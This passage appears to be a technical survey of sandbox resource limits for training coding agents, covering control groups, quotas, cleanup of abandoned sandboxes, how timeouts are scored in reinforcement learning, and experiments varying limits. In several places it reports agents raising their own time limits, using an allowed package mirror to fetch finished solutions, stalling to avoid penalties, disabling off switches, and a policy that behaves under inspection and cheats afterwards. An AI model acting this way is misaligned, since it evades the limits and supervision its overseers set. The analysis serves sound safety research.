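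A process that starts a new session stays in the same control group. To leave the group, it would need permission to write its process ID into another group's file, and a properly configured container doesn't allow this outside the container's own group. Heo describes a `cgroup.kill` file that makes the kernel kill every process in a control group and in all the groups inside it. This includes processes that start during the kill, so it works on a fork bomb. Deleting the sandbox also ends every process inside it.

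A harness can't simply do this after every timeout, because it would also kill the agent's shell and any server the agent still needs. The shell on Amazon's platform keeps the working directory and variables between commands, and killing it loses them. One possible compromise is to give each command its own control group. A timeout would then kill everything that command had started, even in other sessions, and spare servers from earlier commands. The harness would need permission to create control groups inside the sandbox.

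Amazon partly solves this problem in the grading sandboxes it reuses. Its software records which processes are running when it creates the sandbox, compares them with those running after grading, and kills any extra ones. This check found the child process that had survived the group kill. In other sandboxes, such a process can keep running until the platform deletes the sandbox.

### Memory and processor time

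Linux has two kinds of memory limit. When a group of processes reaches the lower one, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the processes and tries to recover memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files. The kernel never kills a process for passing this limit, and usage can rise above it in extreme cases. Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main control where an outside program can watch the group and either give it more memory or end its work.

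The harder limit is `memory.max`. If usage reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group, usually the one using the most memory. A harness typically reports this to the agent as the word "Killed" and exit status 137. The operator can set an option that makes the kernel kill the whole group, which avoids leaving part of a program running.

The kernel sometimes kills the software that runs the agent's commands rather than the command itself. It did this in Amazon's test, where the endless output built up inside that software. The agent then can't receive an error message, because that software would have sent it.

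Files can also count towards the memory limit, because some temporary directories keep their files in memory. Killing a process doesn't delete the files it wrote there, so an agent that has filled such a directory may see harmless commands killed one after another until it deletes the files.

A memory limit can also be too low for the task. Yan and colleagues found 22 tasks, all repairs to a data-processing library, where the known correct repair ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

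Processor quotas slow programs down without killing them. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control* explains that a group of threads receives a fixed amount of processor time in each short period, and that threads which use it up stop until the next period. The default period is 100 milliseconds, so a sandbox with a quota of two processors can use 200 milliseconds of processor time per period. Eight busy threads use this up in 25 milliseconds, then wait for the remaining 75.

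An endless loop running on one thread never reaches this two-processor quota, since one thread can use at most one processor. The quota prevents a program with many threads from taking over the host, but the sandbox can still keep two processors busy for as long as it exists. Only a timeout ends the loop, just as a cloud quota needs an expiry time to cap total spending.

The agent gets no error when it reaches a processor quota. Its commands take longer, and one may time out, so the agent sees a timeout even though the quota caused it. The kernel counts how often it has stopped a group's threads for reaching the quota, and a harness could include that count in the timeout message.

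None of these quotas fully protects other sandboxes on an overcommitted host, because several sandboxes can slow the rest down while each stays within its own quota.

### Disk space, output and downloads

The control-group limit for disks, `io.max`, restricts how fast a group reads and writes, and the kernel delays anything faster. This keeps one busy sandbox from slowing the others too much, but it doesn't stop a disk from filling up. A program held to 100 MB per second can still write 360 GB in an hour. The limit also misses some writes that the kernel holds in memory before sending them to disk. The kernel counts these towards the sandbox that made them on only five filesystems, including the common ext4 and XFS.

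Limiting disk space requires a separate quota or a virtual disk of fixed size. DeepSeek's small virtual machines have their own writable disks, while its containers write to the host's local disk. When a program fills its quota or virtual disk, it gets the error "No space left on device", and the agent can delete something. If Kubernetes evicts the sandbox instead, the agent gets no error and loses its files and running processes.

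Output needs different treatment because it usually reaches the harness through a small buffer. If the harness stops reading, the buffer fills and the program hangs, but if the harness keeps everything it reads, its own memory or storage fills up. Amazon's current software keeps reading but discards anything beyond a set amount. In a repeat of the endless-output test, it read 5,264 MiB and kept running until the normal timeout after 20.01 seconds. The program still used processor time for those 20 seconds, and the cap doesn't apply to output the agent sends to a file, which counts as disk use.

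A cap on how much of a file is read can do damage if other software treats the shortened text as the whole file. An early version of Amazon's software read at most 2,000 lines of a file. In tests, its editing tool made 408 changes to longer files and lost 655,315 lines, an average of about 1,600 per edit. The current editor reads the whole file and verifies its length and contents before writing, even if the model receives only part of it.

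Restricting downloads can prevent some of the disk use. A platform can let a sandbox reach only certain package mirrors, which are servers that offer copies of public software packages. DeepSeek's example request allows PyPI, the main source of Python packages, but blocks NPM, which supplies JavaScript packages. The platform filters each sandbox's traffic by address, port and protocol, and can change the rules between stages of a task.

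These rules limit where packages come from but not how much the agent downloads, so an agent with access to PyPI can still fill its disk with large libraries. Agents may also use an allowed mirror for purposes other than the intended one. For example, DeepSeek's agents used a service for Go packages to fetch code from GitHub, apparently in search of finished solutions.

A label also doesn't guarantee that a network rule is in force. During one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because the software that created them added the label without installing the rule. The current software applies the label only if it also installs the rule.

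### Limits on the number of sandboxes

A quota on each sandbox doesn't limit how many sandboxes a job creates, so DeepSeek's platform also sets limits for users and projects. An authorised person or agent can give part of a project's quota to a subproject. If a project has a quota of 10,000 processor cores and an agent gives 2,000 of them to a subproject, that subproject and any others created inside it can use at most 2,000 cores between them. Control groups work the same way on a single machine.

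The platform also checks each host before a sandbox starts. A central service uses periodic reports to choose a host, but these may be out of date when thousands of requests arrive within a second. The host then checks its own capacity and can refuse, in which case the service tries another. This keeps new sandboxes off hosts that are already short of resources, but it can't predict what the accepted sandboxes will do.

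Amazon has an optional cap on its shared pool of sandboxes, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that jobs can bypass it. If the pool returns an error other than a timeout, the job creates a sandbox directly, even if the error means that the pool is full. Sandboxes created this way handled 4.3% of gradings in one comparison. Amazon also limits how fast each job creates sandboxes, but not how fast several jobs create them together. Before Amazon limited this rate at all, one evaluation created sandboxes so quickly that it disrupted other jobs on the cluster.

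Request limits can interfere with cleanup. Amazon first ran its sandboxes on a managed service that accepted 30 stop requests per second. When many sessions ended together, the trainer sent about 117 per second, partly because it repeated requests that had failed. It sent 8 to 13 stop requests for some sessions, and rollouts timed out.

### Cleaning up after a cancelled request

The surplus sandboxes in Amazon's stress test came from requests that the trainer had abandoned. In the current software, when the trainer abandons a request, the component that creates sandboxes still waits for the sandbox to start, then deletes it or keeps it for a later request. It retries each deletion until the cluster confirms it.

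Each request also carries a unique identifier. If the cluster returns an error, the sandbox may still exist, so the software looks it up by name and deletes it only if the identifier matches. This check is necessary because two jobs can use the same name. Amazon tested a version that deleted the sandbox after any error, and it deleted another owner's sandbox in all 40 trials in which two jobs used the same name.

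Yan and colleagues compared their system, from Amazon, with three others by starting 300 sandboxes on each and cancelling requests at random moments within ten seconds. The Amazon system left no sandboxes behind after 254 cancellations, or after 221 in a run without pacing. The open-source agent-sandbox also left none after 210 cancellations, but OpenSandbox left 191 after 215. CubeSandbox, which uses virtual machines, had only 19 cancellations and left all 19 sandboxes behind.

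The comparison is limited because the team was testing its own product, had spent more effort tuning it, and ran most configurations only once. The long sandbox lifetime in the test also makes OpenSandbox look worse, because its leftover sandboxes could have lasted for a total of 764 sandbox-hours, compared with about 32 at the default lifetime.

The team also deliberately caused failures in 25 trials on a real cluster. Sixteen were cancellations and nine were errors while creating or deleting a sandbox. None left a sandbox behind. Even if these had been a random sample of failures, 25 successes would be compatible with a leak rate of up to 11%. Another 1,000 trials of the final version left nothing unmanaged, but they ran on a simulated cluster, which lacked the delays and competition of a real one.

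Yan and colleagues list several leaks that the system doesn't cover. It never searches the cluster for sandboxes without an owner, so it won't find any that leak in an unanticipated way. It also loses its record of unfinished deletions if the program handling them stops. Kubernetes removes those sandboxes once the training job is gone, but a job may run for days. In one incident, sandboxes remained for about ten minutes after the job ended.

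### Errors that an agent can read

An agent can respond to a limit only if it learns of the limit while it is still working. A process limit or a full disk returns an error during the attempt, so the agent can stop a server, delete files or choose a smaller package. An eviction or a rollout timeout ends the attempt before the agent can change anything. In both cases, what the model learns depends on how the trainer scores the rollout.

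A readable error doesn't help if the harness misreports it. The software in Amazon's four production campaigns could report a failed command as successful if the end of the reply arrived in two pieces. An agent could then believe that a package had installed when the installation had failed because the disk was full. When the team recreated the fault, it affected all 200 failing commands they tried. The records don't show how often it happened in training.

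An agent can ignore a readable error, repeat the same command or try to raise the limit, as The AI Scientist did. To guard against this, a platform can set a lower limit that returns an error and a higher one, outside the agent's control, that ends the sandbox.

| Runaway consumption | Limit that stops it | What the agent sees | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless command | Command timeout | Timeout message | Processor time used before the timeout |
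| Short command repeated without end | Rollout timeout | Nothing, because the rollout ends | Everything used up to that point |
| Fork bomb | Process limit, then a kill of the whole control group | Error when starting any program | Copies keep the processor busy until the kill |
| Forgotten background job | Sandbox deletion or expiry | Usually nothing | Memory and processor time used until then |
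| Growing memory use | Hard memory limit | "Killed", or no reply if the harness's software dies | Lost work, and files still held in memory |
| Too many busy threads | Processor quota, then a timeout | Slower commands | Full use of the quota until the timeout |
| Huge installs or log files | Disk-space quota | "No space left on device", or nothing after an eviction | Heavy disk and network traffic before the limit |
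| Endless output | Cap on what the harness keeps, then a timeout | Shortened output and a timeout message | Processor time used before the timeout |
| Abandoned sandboxes | Cleanup that continues after cancellation, or expiry | Nothing, because no agent is using them | Reserved capacity until deletion |
| Rented cloud machines | Cloud quota or spending limit | An error if the cloud refuses the request | Charges for machines that outlive the sandbox |

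## What theory says a limit does to learning

When a rollout times out, the trainer can count the unfinished attempt as a failure, penalise it more heavily than a failure or leave it out of training. Theorists studied this choice before language models could run commands, mostly using simulated robots and small grid puzzles. Much of what they found applies to an agent with a shell, though some of it depends on estimates that trainers of language models often don't use.

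### Real endings and cut-offs

An attempt, or episode, terminates when the task itself ends, for example when an agent submits its repair or a simulated robot falls over. An outside limit truncates an episode by stopping the agent before the task ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that confusing termination with truncation impairs learning in algorithms that estimate values.

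The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Many algorithms learn it one step at a time. After each action, they move the old estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Bootstrapping means using one estimate to correct another. If the episode has terminated, no rewards follow, so the target is the last reward alone.

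Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and could walk forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true value of walking is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The trainer stops every episode after 50 steps and starts the robot somewhere new. If the algorithm treats each stop as a real ending, one target in 50 leaves out future reward. If every step also looks the same to the robot, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34. That would be the correct value if the robot had a 2% chance at every step of falling and earning nothing more.

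The fix is to keep adding the estimated value of the next situation when a time limit stops the episode, and to drop it only when the task itself ends. Pardo and colleagues used this fix to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The fix depends on a reliable estimate, which an algorithm can't form for situations the agent has hardly ever reached.

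A good estimate would be very useful for coding agents because it would distinguish between rollouts that end in the same timeout. It would be close to zero for a rollout stuck in an endless loop and high for one two minutes from a correct repair.

Sometimes the limit is part of the task. If a deployed agent will also have only an hour, a repair that takes two hours is a failure, and the trainer is right to treat the cut-off as the end of the task. But the agent then needs to know how much time it has left.

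Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 and then loses 1 for every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the last step earns 1, while jumping on the first gives a total of −8. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't tell the last step from the others, so its best policy is never to jump. An agent that can observe it learns to wait nine steps and then jump.

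Learning to hurry works the same way. In another of their examples, a driver is stuck in a queue of cars, nine slots from the exit. Staying in the queue is safe and gains a slot half the time. Overtaking gains a slot 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time, so it makes sense only when time is short. The agent that was told the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking accordingly. Without that information, the agent learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

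A language model has an advantage over these agents because it can look back over its whole transcript and count its turns. But it can't tell how long a command took unless the harness prints the time. A test run that took five seconds looks the same as one that took 200, and the duration also depends on how crowded the host is. If the harness printed the remaining time after each command, an agent near its limit could choose to run one test file instead of the full suite.

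### What the score for a timeout teaches

The group comparison that most agent trainers use does not involve value estimates. Pardo and colleagues note that methods based on complete rewards avoid one kind of error, which is counting value from situations the agent has no time to reach. But a truncated rollout has no complete reward, and the trainer has no value estimate to use instead. It must either assign the rollout a reward or leave it out.

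Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the standard formula for the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The trainer applies this one number to the whole rollout except the machine's output, which the model didn't write.

In an example group of eight rollouts, three succeed, three fail and two time out. A success scores 1 and a failure 0. If timeouts also score 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29. The table compares this with other ways of handling timeouts.

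| Treatment of the two timeouts | Each success | Each failure | Each timeout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masking, with the group recomputed | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |
| Score equal to the average of the other six | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Score of −0.2 | +1.28 | −0.61 | −0.99 |
| Score of −0.5 | +1.22 | −0.41 | −1.22 |

Scoring a timeout as 0, the same as a wrong answer, discourages endless loops but gives an agent without a working repair no reason to stop early. The agent loses no reward by running until the limit, and it might find a repair that works.

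If running out of time scores −0.5, it becomes three times as bad as being wrong, so the agent learns to submit something before the limit. Pu and colleagues used a milder penalty when they trained a model to repair software. A repair that failed its tests scored 0, while a crash, a timeout or an attempt without a usable repair scored −0.2.

Masking leaves the timeouts out, and the model learns only from the other six rollouts. This suits platform faults. *ClawGym II* (2026), a training system for agents, excludes rollouts with explicit sandbox failures from both the group comparison and the update. Scoring such faults as failures can do a lot of damage. *Rollout Cards* (2026), an audit of research code, describes a repository in which an error in the reward program gives a rollout zero, and this zero enters the group average. If seven attempts succeed and such an error gives the eighth a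 zero, the seven get +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65, so the strongest signal in the group discourages an attempt that may have been sound.

The effect of masking also depends on whether the masked rollouts still count in the group's statistics. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, keeps truncated rollouts in the group average and removes them only from the update. If their reward is 0, the successes in the example get +1.29 and the failures −0.77, the same as without masking, but the timeouts themselves produce no update. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives a rollout with an infrastructure error the average score of the valid rollouts, so its advantage is zero. *iCoder-27B* (2026) points out that such filler scores shrink the standard deviation and so increase the size of the other rollouts' advantages, from 1 to 1.15 in the example. Its trainer removes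 these rollouts from every calculation.

Masking is a poor response to a timeout that the agent caused. Suppose the model improves until it never submits a wrong repair, but still runs out of time in two attempts out of eight. If the timeouts are masked, the remaining six rewards are all 1, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing, and the timeouts can continue indefinitely. If the timeouts were scored 0 instead, each would get an advantage of −1.73.

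Training can even make timeouts more likely. Probabilities have to add up to one, so when failures become less likely, something else must become more likely. For example, a policy might have only three habits on a hard task: one that succeeds (12.5% probability), one that fails (62.5%) and one that times out (25%). The policy has an adjustable score for each habit and converts the scores into probabilities. A group of eight attempts contains one success, five failures and two timeouts, and each unit of advantage changes a habit's score by 0.1. The last column shows the probability of a timeout after one update.

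| Scores | Success | Each failure | Each timeout | New probability of a timeout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure 0, timeout 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 25.4% |
| Failure 0, timeout masked | +2.24 | −0.45 | No update | 27.6% |
| Failure 0, timeout −0.5 | +2.31 | 0 | −1.15 | 20.2% |
| Failure −1, timeout 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | 32.7% |

With masking, failures become less likely, and part of the probability they lose goes to timeouts. In this simple model, timeouts become more likely whenever failures are more common than successes. Once successes are more common, the share of timeouts falls again until no failures are left. In this group, a score of 0 keeps the share of timeouts roughly steady, and only the penalty clearly reduces it.

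In a real model, a rollout that times out shares most of its commands with rollouts that finish. Training on the ones that finish therefore also changes how likely the model is to produce the one that times out, and the size of that change can't be derived from theory. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that masking more of the answers that hit a length limit made answers grow towards that limit faster, as this reasoning would predict.

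The right way to handle a timeout depends on its cause, which the trainer often has to guess. Pu and colleagues score a timeout as a failure if the agent caused it, but remove the rollout before computing the group's statistics if the platform was at fault. They know of no exact way to tell these cases apart when an agent can run arbitrary code.

### When stalling beats trying

In the last row of the table, a timeout scores higher than a wrong answer, which is a more serious mistake. A trainer might make it unintentionally by penalising wrong answers to discourage guessing while treating timeouts as neutral.

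If the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a timeout, an agent that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when it tries. This is negative whenever p is below one half. At a 30% chance of success, the average reward is −0.4 for trying and 0 for stalling. The agent can stall with a single command, such as `sleep infinity`, which keeps the sandbox occupied until the time limit.

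On the hard task above, the average reward is −0.5, so a timeout at 0 is better than average and gets an advantage of +0.71. If sampling produces a few stalled rollouts by accident, training makes them more common, even if the model never works out that stalling raises its reward.

Agents have found this kind of solution before. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, applies the same reasoning to an off switch. If being switched off is worth 0, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects a positive reward from continuing, and by seeking it when it expects a negative one.

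For other scores, let a failure cost f and a timeout cost t. Trying is better than stalling if

p > (f − t)/(1 + f)

An agent with any chance of success does better by trying than by timing out, as long as a timeout is penalized at least as heavily as a failure. Subtracting several small penalties from a reward can also discourage honest attempts, because an honest attempt may end up below zero while a rule violation scores exactly zero. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions through repeated searches, prevents this by never letting the reward for a valid attempt fall below zero.

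Penalizing timeouts heavily creates the opposite problem, because it encourages the agent to give up. Suppose an agent without a working repair can submit one that will fail and score 0, or continue with a probability q of succeeding and scoring 1. If it continues and doesn't succeed, it times out and scores −0.5. Continuing then raises the expected score only if q is above one third. With Pu and colleagues' penalty of −0.2, the threshold is one sixth. The agent can't avoid their penalty by submitting nothing, but it can by submitting a useless change that the tests will reject.

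Ending attempts early saves machine time, but the model then trains on fewer of the long, difficult attempts that eventually succeed. *Long-MDR* penalises idling, loops and reaching the limit only when an attempt fails, in order to protect those long successes. It penalises repeated searches even when the answer is correct.

### When a limit leaves nothing to compare

The effect of a zero reward depends on the rest of the group. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write short programs and another to write tests that break them. The sandbox has a ten-second limit, and if execution fails, the trainer retries up to five times with a 60-second pause. Samples that remain unresponsive get zero reward. The team intends this to leave the model unchanged, reasoning that "grouped samples share identical rewards" and therefore have zero advantage.

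This works if the whole group goes unanswered, which is plausible because the trainer combines all the sandbox requests of a training step into one. If only two of eight rollouts went unanswered, their zeros would count as ordinary failures. With three successes and three failures among the other six, each unanswered rollout would get −0.77.

If an endless loop in one program used up the time for its whole group and every program scored zero, training would discourage the looping program no more than the other seven. When Wang and colleagues evaluate finished models, they put a separate timer on each program so that one endless loop doesn't interrupt the rest. The training script printed in their paper has no such timer.

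Tight limits can silence groups even without a fault. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a shorter timeout reduces the success rate on a task from 20% to 5%. The share of groups of eight rollouts that provide any learning signal then falls from 83% to 34%. Pu and colleagues recommend larger groups for hard tasks, and groups of 32 bring the share back to 81%. But that requires four times as many sandboxes, so a limit meant to save machine time could use more of it.

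The trainer learns only from groups with mixed results, which makes hard tasks look easier than they are. On the task with a 5% success rate, mixed groups of eight contain about 15% successes on average. The trainer compares each attempt with its group's average, so the inflated average makes it discourage failures too strongly. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this bias tends to grow as the success rate moves away from one half.

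Partial credit can preserve some of the learning signal. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems in one attempt and counts the answers it completes before the cut-off. Attempts can then earn different rewards even if they all reach the cut-off, whereas with one problem per attempt they would all score the same. A trainer of coding agents could similarly run the tests on the code as it stands at the timeout. *Benchmarks as Software* graded timeouts this way, and some passed. An agent that had finished its repair but left a server running would get credit for the repair, but it would not learn to stop the server.

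### Algorithms that ignore an override

Many limits stop or change a command but leave the rollout running. An agent may learn to avoid such interference, for example by extending its own time limit, as The AI Scientist did.

Orseau and Armstrong explain the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted the outdoor work done and meant the shutdown as a precaution, not as part of the task. Similarly, a coding agent may learn to avoid large builds, even on tasks that need them, because the harness often kills them.

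Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if people interrupt only the trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make outdoor work look better than it is. Masking timeouts has a similar effect because it leaves only the rollouts that finished quickly.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though no further interruption will occur. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will take the best available action next, even if a person has just forced a different one. Forced actions therefore don't lower its estimates. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually came next, forced or not. Its estimates therefore include the interruptions, and it learns to avoid the situations that lead to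 them. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. They also assume that an interruption works by forcing the agent's action. If the interruption is instead an event in the environment, such as an episode ending early with no reward, Q-learning counts the lost reward like any other loss.

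*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to any kind of interference. It distinguishes the action that the policy π selects from what happens in the environment. P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the agent follows π. This probability can represent the effect of a harness that blocks a command, a damaged robot arm or a supervisor who inspects the policy.

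The experiments compared four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, an agent can disable an off switch that might stop it on the way to its goal. In the second, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The third has a real task and a simulated copy, and the agent can cheat in both. In the real task, cheating earns a reward of 3 and honest work earns 2. In the simulation, cheating earns 1 and honest work earns 0. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor forces it to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3.

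| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Supervised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves it on | Drinks | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy would choose | Leaves it on | Drinks | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it |
| Sarsa, using the action that took place | Disables it | Avoids it | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Disables it | Avoids it | Behaves in the simulation and cheats in the real task |

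Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, however they obtain it. In the supervised task, this produced a policy that looks honest under inspection and cheats afterwards. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs of this task.

Q-learning is the easiest algorithm to supervise, because its cheating stays visible. But it ignores all interference with its actions, which includes both the off switch and the effects of whisky, a hazard in a test environment that makes the agent act mostly at random. An algorithm like this will also ignore damage that it does to itself. For example, an agent in a sandbox could fill its own memory until every later command fails.

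### Whether this carries over to language models

Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can change what an algorithm learns by changing which action it records. If the algorithm in the whisky experiment recorded the move the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it, the replacement would look like part of the environment, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

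Trainers of language models normally record the command that the model wrote. If a limit refuses that command, kills the process or quietly substitutes a different command, the override counts as the environment's response, and the final reward reflects its effects. The group-relative method reinforces whatever the model wrote before a high reward, so its response to overrides should be closer to that of evolution strategies than to that of Q-learning. Overrides that lower the reward should teach the model to avoid them, whether by choosing a smaller build or by disabling the limit.

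This is an inference, because neither paper proves anything about policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the group-relative method. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested an early member of the family, REINFORCE, in a single puzzle where a supervisor favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies did well by preferring the worst action, earning 0.55 on average, while REINFORCE earned −0.54, the lowest of five algorithms. They left REINFORCE's behaviour for later work. This result is a poor guide to how agents with a shell would behave, because a harness normally reacts to the command a model has written, not to the probabilities behind it.

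Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the off-switch puzzle without explaining the rules. One Qwen model scored very well on the hidden safety measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for something to collect. It walked onto the square, stopped moving and concluded that it had picked the object up. The study's reinforcement-learning runs used four other environments, so they don't show whether training would have taught a model to disable the switch.

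Masking the rollouts that a limit stops would still leave an agent with an incentive to get around the limit. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) discusses the similar idea of switching off a robot's learning whenever someone presses its stop button. The robot may still discover that locking a door or disabling the operator leads to longer episodes and more reward. Likewise, masking removes the penalty for obeying a time limit and timing out, but if an agent raises its own limit and then passes the tests, that rollout finishes normally and gets a positive advantage.

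### Whether a silent guard leaves the agent reliant on it

An agent may also come to rely on limits that work without it noticing. Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy should not come to rely on a supervisor who steps in during training but not after deployment, such as someone who keeps a self-driving car on the road. Many sandbox protections work without the agent noticing. For example, a platform may delete forgotten servers at the end of a rollout, or a harness may change `make -j` to `make -j4` before running it.

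The `make` example supports the concern. Without the guard, `make -j` might exhaust the sandbox's memory and fail the task, and training would discourage it. The guard makes `make -j` run the same build as the more careful command, so the two succeed equally often and training doesn't favor the careful one. The model may then go on writing `make -j` on machines where nothing limits the build.

But if careless and careful rollouts succeed equally often, training doesn't strengthen the careless habit either. The habit may still change by chance or through whatever else the model learns. Training favours carelessness only if carelessness helps in some way. Forgetting to stop a server might help by saving a turn or a few seconds, which could decide whether a rollout finishes before its limit.

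A model can also learn from a guard that stops processes without telling the agent, if the task suffers as a result. An agent whose processes keep disappearing will fail more often than one that starts fewer of them, and the difference will affect the group comparison. Learning this way may take many rollouts, and the model may learn to avoid the wrong thing, since nothing in the transcript identifies the cause.

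A clear error message helps an agent recover within the rollout, but the agent can come to rely on it. It may learn to start as many compilers as it likes, wait for the error and then try again with four. This works well in training but fails on a machine without the limit, because no error prompts the agent to start fewer compilers.

To discourage waste that doesn't reduce the chance of success, the trainer has to include it in the reward, either through a fixed deduction or through the constrained methods that set a budget. Even a small deduction can have a large effect when every rollout in a group succeeds. If all eight rollouts pass and four of them leave a server running, every reward is 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the trainer deducts 0.1 for each server left running, the mean becomes 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so those four rollouts get an advantage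 of −1 and the others get +1. A deduction of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards.

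## Experiments that change the limits

Theory predicts which way a limit pushes a policy, but not how far. Measuring the size of the effect requires changing the limit and keeping everything else the same. Most researchers who have done this used a finished model, which can show which strategies work under each limit but not what a model would learn if trained under it. A few changed a limit during training, and nearly all of them varied the number of turns or the length of the model's text, not the sandbox's memory, processor time or disk space.

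### More memory and processor time for the same model

The main experiment on machine quotas is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves through a command shell, and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

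The mismatch came from how strictly each platform enforced the processor and memory figures that the benchmark recommends for each task. A container has one setting for the amount of a resource that the cluster guarantees and another for the level at which the cluster kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both, so a program that briefly exceeded its memory could end the whole attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a platform that tolerates brief excess.

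Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from no headroom to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Level at which the cluster kills a container | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---:|---|
| The recommended figure | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended figure | 2.1% | Less than 2 points away, within the noise |
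| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended figure mostly prevented accidental kills. Success barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained.

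Anthropic's explanation is that the agent could now use strategies that need a lot of resources, such as installing large packages, starting heavy subprocesses and running memory-intensive test suites. Some of these attempts must previously have failed without counting as infrastructure errors, as happens when the kernel kills one program but leaves the container running.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first works only if the memory limit is high enough.

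The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug repairs in open-source Python projects. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the success rate rose by 1.54 percentage points. These repairs need fewer resources. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench as the first model, though the size of the effect varied.

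Available resources can also influence an agent's strategy. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), coding agents write software that controls robots. If the sandbox includes a GPU, an agent may train a neural network to control the robot, which uses much more compute than writing a control program. A quota can therefore reduce consumption even if the agent never reaches it, as long as the agent knows what resources it has.

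### Limits that leave scores alone

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher kill level, and set the gap between them so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill level of three times the recommended figure met this test.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a lot of headroom, then chose time, processor and memory limits that don't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour timeout, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Agents had fewer timeouts and errors than on version 3.0, but the maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, so the new limits may not be the only reason. Sonnet 5 still timed out occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

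Generous limits make sense for a benchmark, which is meant to measure what a model can do. In training they would be expensive, because an agent stuck in an endless loop could occupy a sandbox for eight hours, and they would give the model little reason to prefer economical strategies. To teach economy, a trainer has to set at least some limits low enough to affect the score, which the benchmark's maintainers try to avoid.

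Limits also affect grading. Yan and colleagues tested this without an agent by grading the 500 known correct repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They graded each repair under 16 combinations of eight conditions, including processor limits, memory, network access and the time zone. Fifteen repairs passed under some conditions and failed under others; eleven of these depended on network access and four on processor limits. In SWE-Gym, a larger collection of training tasks, the result depended on the conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks.

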